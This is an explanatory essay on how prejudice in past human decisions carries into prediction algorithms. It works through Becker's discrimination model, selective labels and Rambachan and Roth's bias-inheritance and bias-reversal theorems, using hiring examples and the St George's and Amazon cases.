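# Bias in, bias out: how prejudice in past decisions carries into algorithms trained on the results

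## How a prejudiced decision-maker shapes the data

Banks, courts, employers and universities use algorithms to rank people: borrowers by how likely they are to repay, defendants by how likely they are to miss their trial, and job applicants by how well they would do the work. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 60% of the US population lives in places where a risk-assessment tool informs pretrial release decisions. It also mentions the lending company Upstart and the hiring platform Pymetrics as users of similar predictions.

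Engineers build such systems from records of past cases. For example, a manager at a firm may spend years reading résumés, interviewing applicants and choosing whom to hire, while the firm records how each new employee performs. The firm then trains a program on these records. The program finds patterns linking résumés to good performance and uses them to score new applicants. The label is the quantity the firm trains the program to predict, which here is whether an employee performs well.

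Suppose the manager was prejudiced. According to the popular slogan "bias in, bias out", the program will then be prejudiced too. But *Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) proves that under certain conditions the program is biased in the opposite direction. To judge between these claims, we first need to know how a prejudiced manager's hiring decisions shape the records.

### Prejudice as a price

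The standard economic account of prejudice comes from Gary Becker's 1957 book *The Economics of Discrimination*. Becker treated prejudice as a preference like any other, a "taste", and did not try to explain where it comes from. As he explains in his encyclopedia article *Discrimination, Economic*, the strength of a prejudice is measured by how much income people forfeit to avoid employing, working with or buying from members of a group. Becker expected some readers to dislike measuring hatred in money, and replied that a hatred cannot be very strong if the person who feels it will give up nothing to satisfy it.

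*Discrimination* (Williams, 2015), a set of MIT lecture notes, states the model compactly. An employer pays a worker from the disfavoured group a wage w but behaves as if the wage were w + d, where d is Becker's "coefficient of discrimination". For an unprejudiced employer, d is zero. A prejudiced employer choosing between two equally productive workers hires the one from the disfavoured group only if that worker's wage is lower by at least d.

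Often the disfavoured group's pay cannot fall, because minimum wages, union agreements and equal-pay laws can all prevent it. Becker saw that discrimination then costs the employer nothing, since it no longer means passing up cheaper labour, and that it shows up as unemployment instead of low hourly pay. The Open University's *Becker's 'employer taste' model* likewise concludes that a prejudiced firm that must pay everyone alike does not employ the group.

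That conclusion depends on all workers being equally productive. If applicants differ, even a prejudiced employer will hire a member of the disfavoured group who is good enough, and the wage penalty becomes a higher performance requirement. Suppose a good performer is worth p to the firm and everyone earns w. The employer hires from the favoured group when p times the chance of good performance is at least w, and from the disfavoured group when it is at least w + d. Dividing by p shows that applicants from the favoured group need a chance of at least w/p, while those from the disfavoured group need at least w/p + d/p. The difference, d/p, is the prejudice penalty, which economists write as τ (the Greek letter tau). It is the additional expected performance that a prejudiced decision-maker demands from the disfavoured group.

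The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that Becker's model "predicts the absence of the phenomenon it was designed to explain" (quoted in Williams), because prejudiced employers make less money than unprejudiced ones and competition ought to drive them out. Later economists repaired the model in several ways. One was to account for the time and money workers spend looking for work. If this burden is high and workers meet employers more or less at random, the presence of some prejudiced firms is enough to lower the pay that disfavoured workers will accept from any employer. Arrow's objection has less force for the study of algorithms. Records of a prejudiced manager's hiring decisions still reflect that prejudice even if the market later removes the manager, and judges and police officers have no competitors who could undercut them.

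### The decision rule

Rambachan and Roth wrote the behaviour of such a decision-maker as a rule. Let X stand for the recorded features of an applicant, such as education and work history. Let U stand for unrecorded information, meaning whatever the manager noticed when deciding that never reached the firm's files; conduct in the interview is the usual example. R marks the group, with 1 for the disfavoured group and 0 for everyone else, and Y is 1 if the person performs well and 0 if not. The manager hires when

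E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c + τR.

The left side is expected performance given everything the manager knows, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the chance of performing well. On the right, c is the bar that every applicant has to clear. R is 0 for the favoured group, so their bar is c, while the bar for the disfavoured group is c + τ. If τ is zero, the manager is unprejudiced. The larger τ is, the higher a disfavoured applicant's expected performance has to be.

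The sign in front of τ depends on whether the decision burdens or benefits the person. Rambachan and Roth first set out their model for police searches, where a prejudiced officer needs less suspicion to search a Black pedestrian than a white one. The threshold for a search is therefore c − τR, and prejudice brings more members of the group into the records. In hiring, lending and university admissions, the sign is positive, and prejudice keeps members of the group out of the records.

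The rule idealizes the manager by assuming that they weigh the evidence correctly and want only the performance that the firm later measures. Real decision-makers may have other aims. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) points out that judges may care about racial inequities or about violent crime in particular, as well as the overall risk of crime that an algorithm predicts. A difference between two bars could then reflect an aim missing from the data. The model also assumes that the performance records are fair, so that prejudice affects who gets the job but not the later appraisal.

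### Statistical discrimination and mistaken beliefs

In Becker's model of taste-based discrimination, someone who dislikes a group holds its members to a higher bar than their expected performance warrants. Economists contrast this with statistical discrimination, in which the employer feels no dislike but cannot see how productive an applicant will be and so uses group membership as a clue. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2020), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, trace statistical discrimination to work from the 1970s. In Edmund Phelps's version, the groups differ in average productivity for reasons outside the model. In Arrow's, the difference is part of a self-fulfilling equilibrium. In Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain's, the employer may think one group's productivity varies more than the other's.

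The decision rule separates taste-based from statistical discrimination by including group membership, R, twice. Inside the expectation, R helps predict performance, and a manager who uses it correctly there is discriminating statistically. In the τ term, which represents taste, R only changes the threshold that expected performance must meet.

Beliefs about groups can also be wrong. In the model of Bohren and colleagues, an evaluator estimates a worker's productivity from the worker's group and a signal, such as a test or an interview, and then compares the estimate with a hiring threshold. Discrimination is taste-based if the threshold differs between groups and statistical if the evaluator's beliefs about them differ. Statistical discrimination is accurate if those beliefs match the true distributions and inaccurate if they do not. An observer who sees only whom the evaluator hires cannot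 tell these kinds of discrimination apart, because a somewhat higher threshold and a somewhat lower opinion of the group can produce exactly the same decisions.

In their experiment, participants playing employers looked at 20 profiles of workers who had answered a series of questions, and named the highest wage they would pay each one. They offered Americans less than Indians, although the two groups had done equally well. When the researchers asked, the employers said they expected Americans to do much worse. After seeing the true averages, they changed their offers on ten further profiles in the direction that corrected the mistake. An analyst who assumed that the employers already knew the averages would have wrongly attributed the gap to dislike. Of 105 empirical papers on discrimination that Bohren and colleagues found in ten leading journals between 1990 and 2018, 49 tested whether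 discrimination was taste-based or statistical, but only seven tested whether beliefs were inaccurate.

Rambachan and Roth avoid the difficulty by letting τ cover preferences, costs and misperceptions alike. This is defensible for their purpose, since the hiring records used to train an algorithm contain the results of the decisions but not the motives. The distinction matters much more to anyone trying to change the manager's behaviour, because accurate information can correct a mistaken belief but may do nothing about dislike.

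### An example with two groups

Suppose, for example, that 400 people from group A and 400 from group B apply for the same kind of job, all with identical résumés. In each group, 100 applicants have a 0.2 chance of performing well, 100 have a 0.4 chance, 100 have a 0.6 chance and 100 have a 0.8 chance. The interviewer, who is also the manager, can see each applicant's chance, but the firm's files contain only the résumé and the group. The bar is 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B, so c is 0.5 and τ is 0.2.

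| Chance of performing well | Applicants in each group | Hired from A | Hired from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| Average chance | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The manager hires half of group A and a quarter of group B. On average, 140 of the 200 people hired from A perform well (a rate of 0.7), as do 80 of the 100 hired from B (a rate of 0.8). Yet the two groups of applicants are exactly alike, and if the firm hired everyone, the success rate would be 0.5 in both.

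The manager's prejudice harms only the 100 applicants from B with a chance of 0.6, who would have been hired if they had belonged to A. Each clears the ordinary bar by 0.1, so when the manager turns them all away, the firm loses the equivalent of ten good performances, after subtracting the cost of employing them. This loss is the price of prejudice in Becker's sense. In a 1993 remark quoted by the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation, Becker used the words "I'm losing" to describe an employer who passes over an equally productive and cheaper Black applicant.

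Managers with other biases would have left the same records. Suppose a manager had no dislike of B and applied the bar of 0.5 to everyone, but underrated each B applicant's chance by 0.2. That manager would reject a B applicant whose true chance was 0.6, mistaking it for 0.4, and accept one whose true chance was 0.8, mistaking it for 0.6. Favouritism towards A could also produce these records. *Discrimination, Taste For*, another encyclopedia article, uses the word nepotism for sacrificing income to stay close to a group. A manager whose ordinary bar was 0.7 but who accepted members of A at 0.5 would hire the same 300 people. The example rules out only accurate statistical discrimination, because the interviewer already sees each applicant's chance and the groups have the same mix of chances, so knowing the group adds no information.

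### Outcomes for the accepted only

The firm accepts 300 of its 800 applicants and finds out how they perform. These 300 are the accepted pool. The firm will only ever know the other 500 applicants' résumés, their group and that they were rejected, because applicants it rejected have no performance at the firm to record.

Computer scientists call this situation selective labels. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, describe it as data in which the observed outcomes are a consequence of human decision-makers' choices. In their example of bail, one can observe whether a defendant fails to return to court only if the judge let the defendant go. A bank is in the same position with the applicants it refused, and Liu and colleagues note that lenders call attempts to deal with the problem reject inference. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*,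 a November 2026 paper on predicting heart attacks and related emergencies from electrocardiograms, connects the problem with what medical statisticians have called verification bias since at least 1983, in which only the patients whom a doctor sends for a definitive test receive a definitive diagnosis.

The child-maltreatment hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, takes more than 15,000 calls a year, and call workers decide which to investigate. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) studied 83,311 referrals from 2010 to 2014, each described by over 800 variables. The outcome of interest was whether the authorities placed the child outside the home within two years, but the researchers had that outcome only for calls that a worker had chosen to pursue.

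De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe the problem in terms of two probabilities. A firm wants to know P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that a person with features X performs well, but from its records it can estimate P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance that such a person performs well given that a human accepted them (D = 1). In the example, the first probability is 0.5 for both groups, while the second is 0.7 for A and 0.8 for B.

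The accepted pool therefore differs from the applicants both in how many people come from each group and in who those people are. Group B made up half of the applicants but a third of the hires. Its hires all come from the top quarter of the group, while group A's come from the top half.

The small number of hires from B is the lesser problem, because more data can make up for it. With 100 hires, chance will typically move their measured success rate about four percentage points up or down. If ten times as many people applied to the same manager, that would shrink to little more than one point. But the measured rate would still settle at 0.8, which is the wrong figure for the applicants as a whole.

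Prejudice causes only part of the error. An unprejudiced manager with good judgement would have picked the better half of each group, and the hires from A and B would both have succeeded at a rate of 0.7, against a true rate of 0.5. That gap of 0.2 comes from competent interviewing. The further rise from 0.7 to 0.8 for group B comes from τ. The rejected members of B are also better than the rejected members of A, with an average chance of success of 0.4 against 0.3. Of the 300 people the manager turned away from B, 120 would have done well, but none of this is visible in the files.

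All of this depends on the interview being unrecorded. If the firm had written down what the interviewer saw, an analyst could compare applicants with the same chance of success, and would find that those with a chance of 0.8 succeed equally often whichever group they come from. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats a decision-maker who observes more than the algorithm does as a complication in addition to selective labels. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, adds that the difficulty extends to testing, since the data for judging a new system come from the human decisions it is supposed to improve on.

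### When the manager sees only the résumé

Without the interview, the manager has only the identical résumés, so all 800 applicants have the same expected performance, 0.5. The manager hires all 400 applicants from group A, because 0.5 just meets the bar for that group, and none from group B, whose bar is 0.7.

For group A, the accepted pool is now the whole applicant population, so its success rate of 0.5 is the true one. This is selection on recorded features, meaning that acceptance depends only on information in the data, apart from chance. Statisticians call the absent outcomes "missing at random", a confusing name because the selection can be entirely deliberate. The term means that among people with the same recorded features, those with known outcomes do not differ systematically from those without.

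The condition doesn't help with group B, because there is nobody with a known outcome to compare with. The usual statistical methods for correcting a skewed sample also require that every kind of person had some chance of being included. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this requirement is rarely reasonable under selective labels, even when the human saw nothing that is missing from the data. In some of their cases, the law rules people out. In New Hampshire, for example, a defendant arrested for murder or accused of violating a domestic-violence protective order may be ineligible for release before trial. A prejudiced manager with a fixed bar also leaves some kinds of people with no chance of being included, though no law requires it.

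With the interview, the records include people from B, but they are unrepresentative of the applicants who share their résumé. Without the interview, selection among applicants with the same résumé is harmless, but the records include no one from B. Strong enough prejudice can also exclude B entirely in the version with the interview. If τ were above 0.3, the bar for B would exceed 0.8, and not even the best candidates from B would get in.

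Where the firm has no records, it has to base its estimates on something else. It could assume that B applicants perform like A applicants with the same résumé. Or, if the manager hired any B applicants with stronger résumés, it could look at how they performed and guess how much worse those with weaker résumés would do. The first assumption gives the right answer here, 0.5, because the example made the groups alike. A real firm couldn't check that assumption because it would have no B employees with that résumé.

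## The view that algorithms inherit prejudice

The firm knows how 300 of its 800 applicants performed, but it knows the manager's decision on all 800. It could train its program to predict that decision instead of performance, and then use the predictions to choose applicants. In that case "bias in, bias out" is correct. The more prejudiced the manager was, the worse the program treats group B, a pattern that Rambachan and Roth call bias inheritance.

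The best-known defenders of the slogan "bias in, bias out" are legal scholars, and they don't all mean the same thing by it. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst worry that programs will copy prejudiced judgements. Sandra Mayson's argument is broader, and part of it would hold even if no past decision-maker had been prejudiced.

### Tainted examples

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) applied American employment discrimination law to data mining, the search for useful patterns in large sets of records. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) had already presented the argument to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces that law.

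On this view, engineers give the program many examples of good and less good employees instead of telling it what a good employee looks like, and it works out which details distinguish the two. Prejudice can enter through the judgements attached to the examples. If an employer has consistently rejected people with degrees from women's colleges or historically black colleges, a program trained on those decisions may learn to reject certain women and black applicants too. Nothing in the data marks the old decisions as unfair, and the computer "necessarily takes its training examples as ground truth". Prejudiced performance ratings would have a similar effect.

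Prejudice can also leave the employer with too few examples from a group. Barocas and Selbst think this matters most when different qualities predict success in different groups. Suppose a few older employees excel at a job, but their credentials differ from those of the many younger employees who also excel. The program will probably give more weight to the younger employees' credentials because it has more examples of them.

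Barocas and Selbst argue that flaws in the data often allow algorithms to inherit prejudice, which is a weaker claim than "bias in, bias out". They also think data mining could reduce discrimination by limiting the role of individual bias. Some of the harms they describe can occur without a prejudiced manager. Evolv, a company that built tools to predict which employees would quit, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. It dropped distance from consideration because, where neighbourhoods are segregated, distance can be closely tied to race. Using it could shut people out of jobs even if it accurately predicted who would quit.

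### St George's

The clearest documented case of a program that copied human decisions predates modern machine learning. Geoffrey Franglen, who worked at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, wrote a program to reduce the work of choosing which applicants to interview, and the school hoped it would also make selection more consistent. According to *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), Franglen analysed how staff made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the computer did all the initial selection. The national application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from surname and place of birth.

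Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, found out by accident. In *A racist episode* (2020), he recalls walking past an open office door in November 1986 and seeing an administrator, William Evans, processing applications. At Collier's request, Evans entered one applicant as "male/Caucasian", and the program gave a score of 19. Evans then changed the entry to "female/non Caucasian", and the score rose to 37. Higher scores were worse, so the school would have interviewed the first version of the applicant and rejected the second. Evans said that the program penalized race much more heavily than sex. He had raised concerns two years earlier, and his manager had told him to keep them confidential. Franglen replied "It used to be worse" when Collier confronted him.

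Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's race relations law. The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. Yet the school had a better record than most of its London rivals. Twelve percent of its students had names that did not sound European, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson pointed out that such percentages are of little use without the percentage among applicants, which no one collected. Likewise, in the running example, Group B makes up a third of the manager's hires, which might look respectable to someone who didn't know that it made up half of the applicants.

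Lowry and Macpherson concluded that the program only reproduced existing bias and added none of its own. That is probably right, but the correlation alone doesn't prove it. If grades depended mostly on other things, such as exam results, the program could have agreed closely with the panel overall while penalizing foreign names somewhat more or less than the panel did. Collier's test could not rule this out because it showed only the program's penalty.

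### Predicting the manager's decision

Franglen tuned the program by hand, whereas a modern firm would train one automatically, but in both cases the label is the human decision. Rambachan and Roth's Theorem 2, stated for police searches and reversed here to fit hiring, shows what follows from using that label.

Let D be 1 if the manager hires an applicant and 0 if not. The program estimates P(D = 1 | X, R), the share of applicants with a given résumé and group whom the manager hired. By the theorem, this share falls or stays the same for the disfavoured group as the prejudice penalty τ rises.

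The proof is short. Write m for an applicant's chance of performing well as the manager sees it, which is the E[Y | X, U, R] of the decision rule. Among B applicants with the same résumé x, the manager hires everyone whose m reaches the bar, so

P(D = 1 | X = x, R = 1) = P(m ≥ c + τ | X = x, R = 1).

Now compare two managers, one with penalty τ₁ and the other with a larger penalty τ₂. The first would hire everyone the second would hire, and also the applicants who clear the lower bar but not the higher one. The difference between their hiring rates is therefore

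P(c + τ₁ ≤ m < c + τ₂ | X = x, R = 1).

This is a share of applicants, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if nobody falls between the two bars. The bar for group A does not depend on τ, so A's hiring rate does not change.

In the example, an unprejudiced manager would have hired half of each group. Setting τ to 0.2 raises the bar for B applicants from 0.5 to 0.7, which excludes those with a 0.6 chance, a quarter of the group. Predicted acceptance for B therefore drops from 0.50 to 0.25, while for A it remains 0.50.

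A program that turns these predictions into decisions can do more damage than the manager did. Suppose the firm has 800 new applicants just like the old ones and gives its 300 jobs to those with the highest scores. Every A applicant scores 0.50 and every B applicant scores 0.25, so all 300 jobs go to A. The manager hired 100 people from B after picking out the strongest in interviews. The program has only the résumé and the group, so it scores every applicant at their group's past hiring rate. Real résumés vary, so the exclusion would rarely be this complete, but a cutoff can still turn a difference in hiring rates into near-total exclusion.

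The theorem needs few assumptions. It holds even if the manager saw nothing beyond what is in the files. If the manager had only the résumés, they would hire everyone from A and no one from B, and the predicted acceptances would be 1 and 0. Rambachan and Roth also show that the result holds if the manager's assessments contain random error.

### Why firms use this label, and why a better fit doesn't help

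Firms have practical reasons for training on past decisions. They have a decision for every applicant as soon as the manager makes it, but performance takes months or years to show and can be observed only for the people hired. Performance is also hard to define. Barocas and Selbst stress that employers talk loosely about "good" candidates, while a program needs something specific and measurable. The manager's past choices meet that need and are already on file. Sometimes imitation is the whole purpose. St George's, for example, wanted the same selections with less work. Rambachan and Roth cite several papers that describe the human decision as a common label for hiring algorithms.

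A firm that has chosen this label can't remove the prejudice by collecting more of the same data, because that would only bring B's estimated hiring rate closer to 0.25.

The usual tests would not reveal a problem either. Engineers typically check a program on cases they kept back from training, but the labels in those cases are also the manager's decisions. One common measure of error is the average squared difference between the score and the label. If the program gives every B applicant a score of 0.25, its error on that group is 0.1875. If it gives them 0.50, the score that A applicants get, its error rises to 0.25, so the test favours the program that reproduces the manager's prejudice.

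Richer data could make the program copy the manager's decisions even more exactly. Suppose the firm began recording the interview, so that the program's data included each applicant's chance of performing well. The program could then learn the manager's cutoff for each group and predict the decisions perfectly, accepting A applicants with a chance of 0.6 and rejecting B applicants with the same chance. The same records would correct a program trained to predict performance instead.

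US employment law gives another reason not to confuse this kind of accuracy with merit. Barocas and Selbst explain that when a hiring procedure disproportionately affects a protected group, an employer can defend it by showing that it is related to the job. Under federal guidelines, the evidence may be a significant correlation between the procedure and "important elements of job performance". Accurately predicting whom a manager liked does not establish that correlation.

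More data doesn't help when the label itself records prejudice, but it helps with some of the other problems that Barocas and Selbst describe. If a firm has too few older employees to learn what makes them succeed, more records of older employees would be useful. If it relies on a university's reputation because it knows little else about an applicant, more detail could reveal able people it would otherwise overlook.

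### The Amazon tool

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the most cited example of "bias in, bias out", but it is harder to classify than St George's. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, relied on five people familiar with the project, who spoke anonymously. From 2014 a team in Edinburgh, which grew to around a dozen people, built 500 models for particular jobs and locations. Each recognized some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés, and the tool rated applicants from one to five stars. The team trained the models on patterns in résumés that applicants, mostly men, had sent to Amazon over ten years.

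By 2015 Amazon had realized that the tool's ratings for software developer and other technical jobs were not neutral between men and women. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates from two women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to treat the terms it had identified neutrally, but could not be sure that other terms would not have a similar effect. It had disbanded the team by early 2017. According to Dastin's sources, recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

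Dastin does not say what Amazon's models were trained to predict, and the explanation for their penalty on the word "women's" depends on it. If they were trained to predict whether Amazon had hired an applicant, the shortage of women among applicants wouldn't explain the penalty by itself, because a small group can still have a high hiring rate. The models would have learned the penalty only if applicants with "women's" on their résumés had fared worse than otherwise similar applicants, which might point to prejudiced recruiters.

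*Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, Goodman's article for the American Civil Liberties Union, instead interprets the tool as looking for résumés that resembled those in its training data. Such a tool would penalize women because few of those résumés came from women, even if Amazon's recruiters had treated every applicant fairly. Bad data could also have contributed, since the tool often recommended unqualified people and, by the end, was producing results almost at random. The case is good evidence that a program can pick up signs of an applicant's sex from the wording of a résumé, but much weaker evidence that Amazon's tool inherited prejudice from recruiters.

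### Counting the rejected as failures

A firm that wants to predict performance can still have much the same problem if it fills in missing outcomes carelessly. Suppose its database has a column for "successful employee", with a 1 for everyone the firm hired who did well and a 0 for everyone else. The zeros then include both people who did the job badly and people who were never hired. Rambachan and Roth write this label as the outcome multiplied by the decision, or Y × D in the notation used here, and note that it is common in certain medical applications. There, the equivalent mistake would be to record patients as healthy because no doctor had tested them.

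Their Theorem 3 shows that this label also passes on the manager's prejudice, and the proof is nearly the same. When τ rises, the applicants between the old bar and the new one are no longer hired. Each previously added a chance m of success to the group's total and now adds nothing. Since m can't be negative, the group's predicted rate of being "accepted and successful" falls or stays the same.

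The manager hired 200 of the 400 applicants from A, and 140 of those hired did well, a rate of 0.35 successes per applicant. An unprejudiced manager would have produced the same rate for B. The prejudiced manager turned away 100 people from B who each had a 0.6 chance of doing well. This removed 60 expected successes and lowered B's rate to 80 out of 400, or 0.20.

| Prejudice penalty (τ) | Hired from B | Predicted acceptance, B | Predicted "accepted and successful", B |
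|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For A, the two predictions are 0.50 and 0.35 in every row.

At a penalty of 0.2, B's predicted acceptance rate is half of A's, but its rate of being both accepted and successful is a little more than half of A's (0.20 against 0.35). This is because the second rate is the share of the group the manager hired multiplied by the share of those hires who succeeded. Prejudice lowers B's hiring rate from 0.50 to 0.25 but raises the success rate of its hires from 0.7 to 0.8. By Theorem 3, the fall always outweighs the rise.

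Rambachan and Roth tested both theorems in a simulation based on New York City's Stop, Question and Frisk program, using records of searches from 2008 to 2013. They first estimated each person's chance of carrying contraband from the officer's stated reason for the stop and features such as age and location. They then simulated police who searched only people whose estimated chance was above a threshold, which was lower for African Americans than for white people. By moving the thresholds, they varied the share of searches that fell on African Americans from 80% to 95%. They then hid the officer's reason and trained new models on the remaining data. As the simulated prejudice grew, models trained to predict a search, or a search that found contraband, placed more African Americans in the top half of predicted risk. The simulation shows that the effect appears with a finite amount of data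 and an ordinary statistical method, which the proofs leave out. It can't show that real officers behave this way, because the simulated officers followed the rule that the theorems assume.

Rambachan and Roth present these results as a formal version of an informal argument in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019). With either label, prejudice changes the quantity the program predicts but not which people are in the data, since the data include every applicant.

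### Prediction as a mirror

In a law article also called *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson (2019) examines the tools that courts and police use to estimate whether someone will commit a crime. Mayson argues that prediction projects past patterns into the future. If an event happened more often to Black people than to white people in the records, an accurate program will predict it more often for Black people. Judges who rely on experience and intuition do the same, only less precisely, so on Mayson's account getting rid of the algorithm would not remove the disparity.

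Much then depends on which event the program predicts. Most of these tools are meant to predict crime, but they generally predict arrest, because nobody has a record of who committed every past crime. In the FBI figures that Mayson cites for 2017, arrests cleared only 45.6% of violent offences and 17.6% of property offences. That year, the national arrest rate for Black people was at least twice the rate for white people in every category except drink-driving, liquor-law violations and drunkenness, and about seven times as high for murder and robbery.

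Mayson gives two possible explanations for such gaps. One is that policing may distort the records. Black and white Americans use marijuana at similar rates, for example, but police have arrested Black users far more often. An arrest record then resembles the "accepted and successful" label, because people are generally recorded as offenders only if they committed a crime and the police caught them. A program trained on such records treats everyone else as law-abiding. The more closely the police watch a group, the more of its offences they record, much as in Theorem 3. The resemblance is imperfect because police also arrest innocent people.

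The other possibility is that rates of a particular crime differ between groups. Mayson attributes any such difference to segregation, poverty and unequal opportunity, not to an innate tendency, and takes no position on how much of the gap in arrests for violence it explains. If the difference exists, the program would give the groups different scores even if every police officer had a τ of zero. This explanation is a claim about inequality in society, and Theorems 2 and 3 neither prove nor refute it.

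The two explanations call for different remedies. If the records are distorted, the authorities should predict something they can measure more fairly, or not use the records for prediction. If the difference is real, Mayson argues that adjusting the program will only hide it or move the harm elsewhere. She argues that the authorities should instead change how they respond to the prediction, by offering high-risk people support where possible rather than detaining them.

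The mirror argument is hard to dispute as a description of accurate prediction, but it leads to "bias in, bias out" only if the records show the disfavoured group doing worse. The hiring records show this if the program predicts who gets hired, since the manager hired half of A and a quarter of B. But among those hired, B succeeded more often than A, at a rate of 0.8 compared with 0.7, so a program that mirrored the records of success would score B higher.

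## The view that prediction can reverse prejudice

Suppose the firm instead trains its program on the performance of the 300 people the manager hired. Because the résumés are identical, the program scores every new applicant at their group's past success rate, 0.7 for A and 0.8 for B. An unprejudiced manager's records would have produced 0.7 for both, so B scores higher than A only because the manager was prejudiced against B.

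Rambachan and Roth prove that, under certain conditions, the more prejudiced a decision-maker was against a group, the more favourably a program trained on the results of those decisions treats that group. They call this bias reversal, though in a 2019 draft they called it "algorithmic affirmative action".

### What the result requires

The hiring example meets all three conditions required for bias reversal: selective labels, taste-based discrimination, and unrecorded information that helps to predict performance.

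The effect disappears if any one of these conditions is missing. If the firm could observe how all 800 applicants would have performed, it would find a success rate of 0.5 in both groups, wherever the manager had set the bar. If the manager had held everyone to the same bar, there would be no prejudice to reverse.

The reversal requires the manager to use information that isn't in the files. If the manager sees only what is in the files, any B applicants who are hired are typical of B applicants with the same résumé. A more prejudiced manager may stop hiring B applicants with that résumé, but can't change the success rate of any who are hired.

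### Why a higher bar raises the prediction

Rambachan and Roth state their Theorem 1 for police searches and extend it to hiring in a corollary. The hiring version goes as follows.

As before, m is an applicant's chance of performing well as the manager sees it after the interview. Let μ be the average of m among all applicants with the same résumé and group. The firm wants its program to estimate μ, which is 0.5 for both groups in the example. Let V be m − μ, which is how much better or worse the applicant looked after the interview than the résumé and group alone would suggest. V averages zero across all applicants with the same résumé and group.

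The manager hires a B applicant when m is at least c + τ. Since m equals μ + V, this is the same as hiring when V is at least T, where

T = c + τ − μ.

Given enough data, the program's prediction for B applicants with résumé x is the success rate of those the manager hired:

E[Y | X = x, R = 1, D = 1] = E[m | X = x, R = 1, V ≥ T] = μ + E[V | X = x, R = 1, V ≥ T].

The first equality replaces each person's actual outcome with their chance of success. This is valid because the manager decided using the résumé, the interview and the group, and m accounts for all three, so people hired with a 0.6 chance of success will do well 60% of the time. The second equality splits m into μ and V, and takes μ outside the average because it is the same for everyone with that résumé and group.

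So the prediction is the true average plus a selection term, the average V of the people hired. When τ increases, T rises from T₁ to T₂, and the manager stops hiring applicants whose V lies between T₁ and T₂. Each of them has a lower V than everyone who still gets hired, so losing them raises the average, or leaves it unchanged if there were no such applicants. The prediction for B therefore rises or stays the same as τ grows. A's threshold, c − μ, doesn't contain τ, so A's prediction doesn't change.

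In the example, V is −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 or 0.3. Applicants from A with 0.1 or 0.3 pass their bar of 0.5. They average 0.2, so the program predicts 0.7. Only applicants with 0.3 pass the bar of 0.7 for B, so it predicts 0.8. The table shows the results for B at other bars.

| Bar for B | Prejudice penalty (τ) | Hired from B | Average V of those hired | Predicted success, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 400 | 0 | 0.5 |
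| 0.3 | −0.2 | 300 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | – | – |

For A, the prediction is 0.7 in every row.

A negative τ means that the manager favoured B. With a bar of 0.3, the manager hires 300 people from B instead of 200, and the extra hires lower the group's success rate to 0.6, below A's. Rambachan and Roth point out that a program trained on the decisions of someone who practised affirmative action could therefore work against the group that person was trying to help. For instance, if a university admitted members of a disadvantaged group at a lower bar and then trained a program on its students' grades, the program might give applicants from that group lower scores.

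The proof does not require the two groups to be alike. Suppose each B applicant's chance of performing well were 0.1 lower than in the example, making the four chances 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, with an average of 0.4. If the manager were unprejudiced, the program would score B at 0.6 and A at 0.7, but if the manager had a τ of 0.2, the program would score both groups at 0.7. The equal scores would result from both a real difference between the groups and a prejudice that hid it, and an analyst who saw only the scores might conclude that there was no difference and no prejudice.

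### From scores to jobs

Rambachan and Roth consider a firm that hires everyone whose score reaches a fixed cutoff. If the old manager had been more prejudiced against B, the firm would still hire every B applicant it would otherwise have hired, and possibly others. Its treatment of A would not change. With a cutoff of 0.75, for example, the firm would hire nobody from B if the old manager had been unprejudiced, but everybody from B if the old manager had a τ of 0.2.

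Many firms instead have a fixed number of jobs. If this firm has 300 jobs and 800 new applicants like the old ones, all 300 jobs go to B. When the firm trained its program to predict the manager's decisions, all 300 went to A. The manager, applicants and hiring decisions are the same in both cases, which differ only in the label and the records used. With performance as the label, the outcomes are sound and prejudice affects only which people the program learns from.

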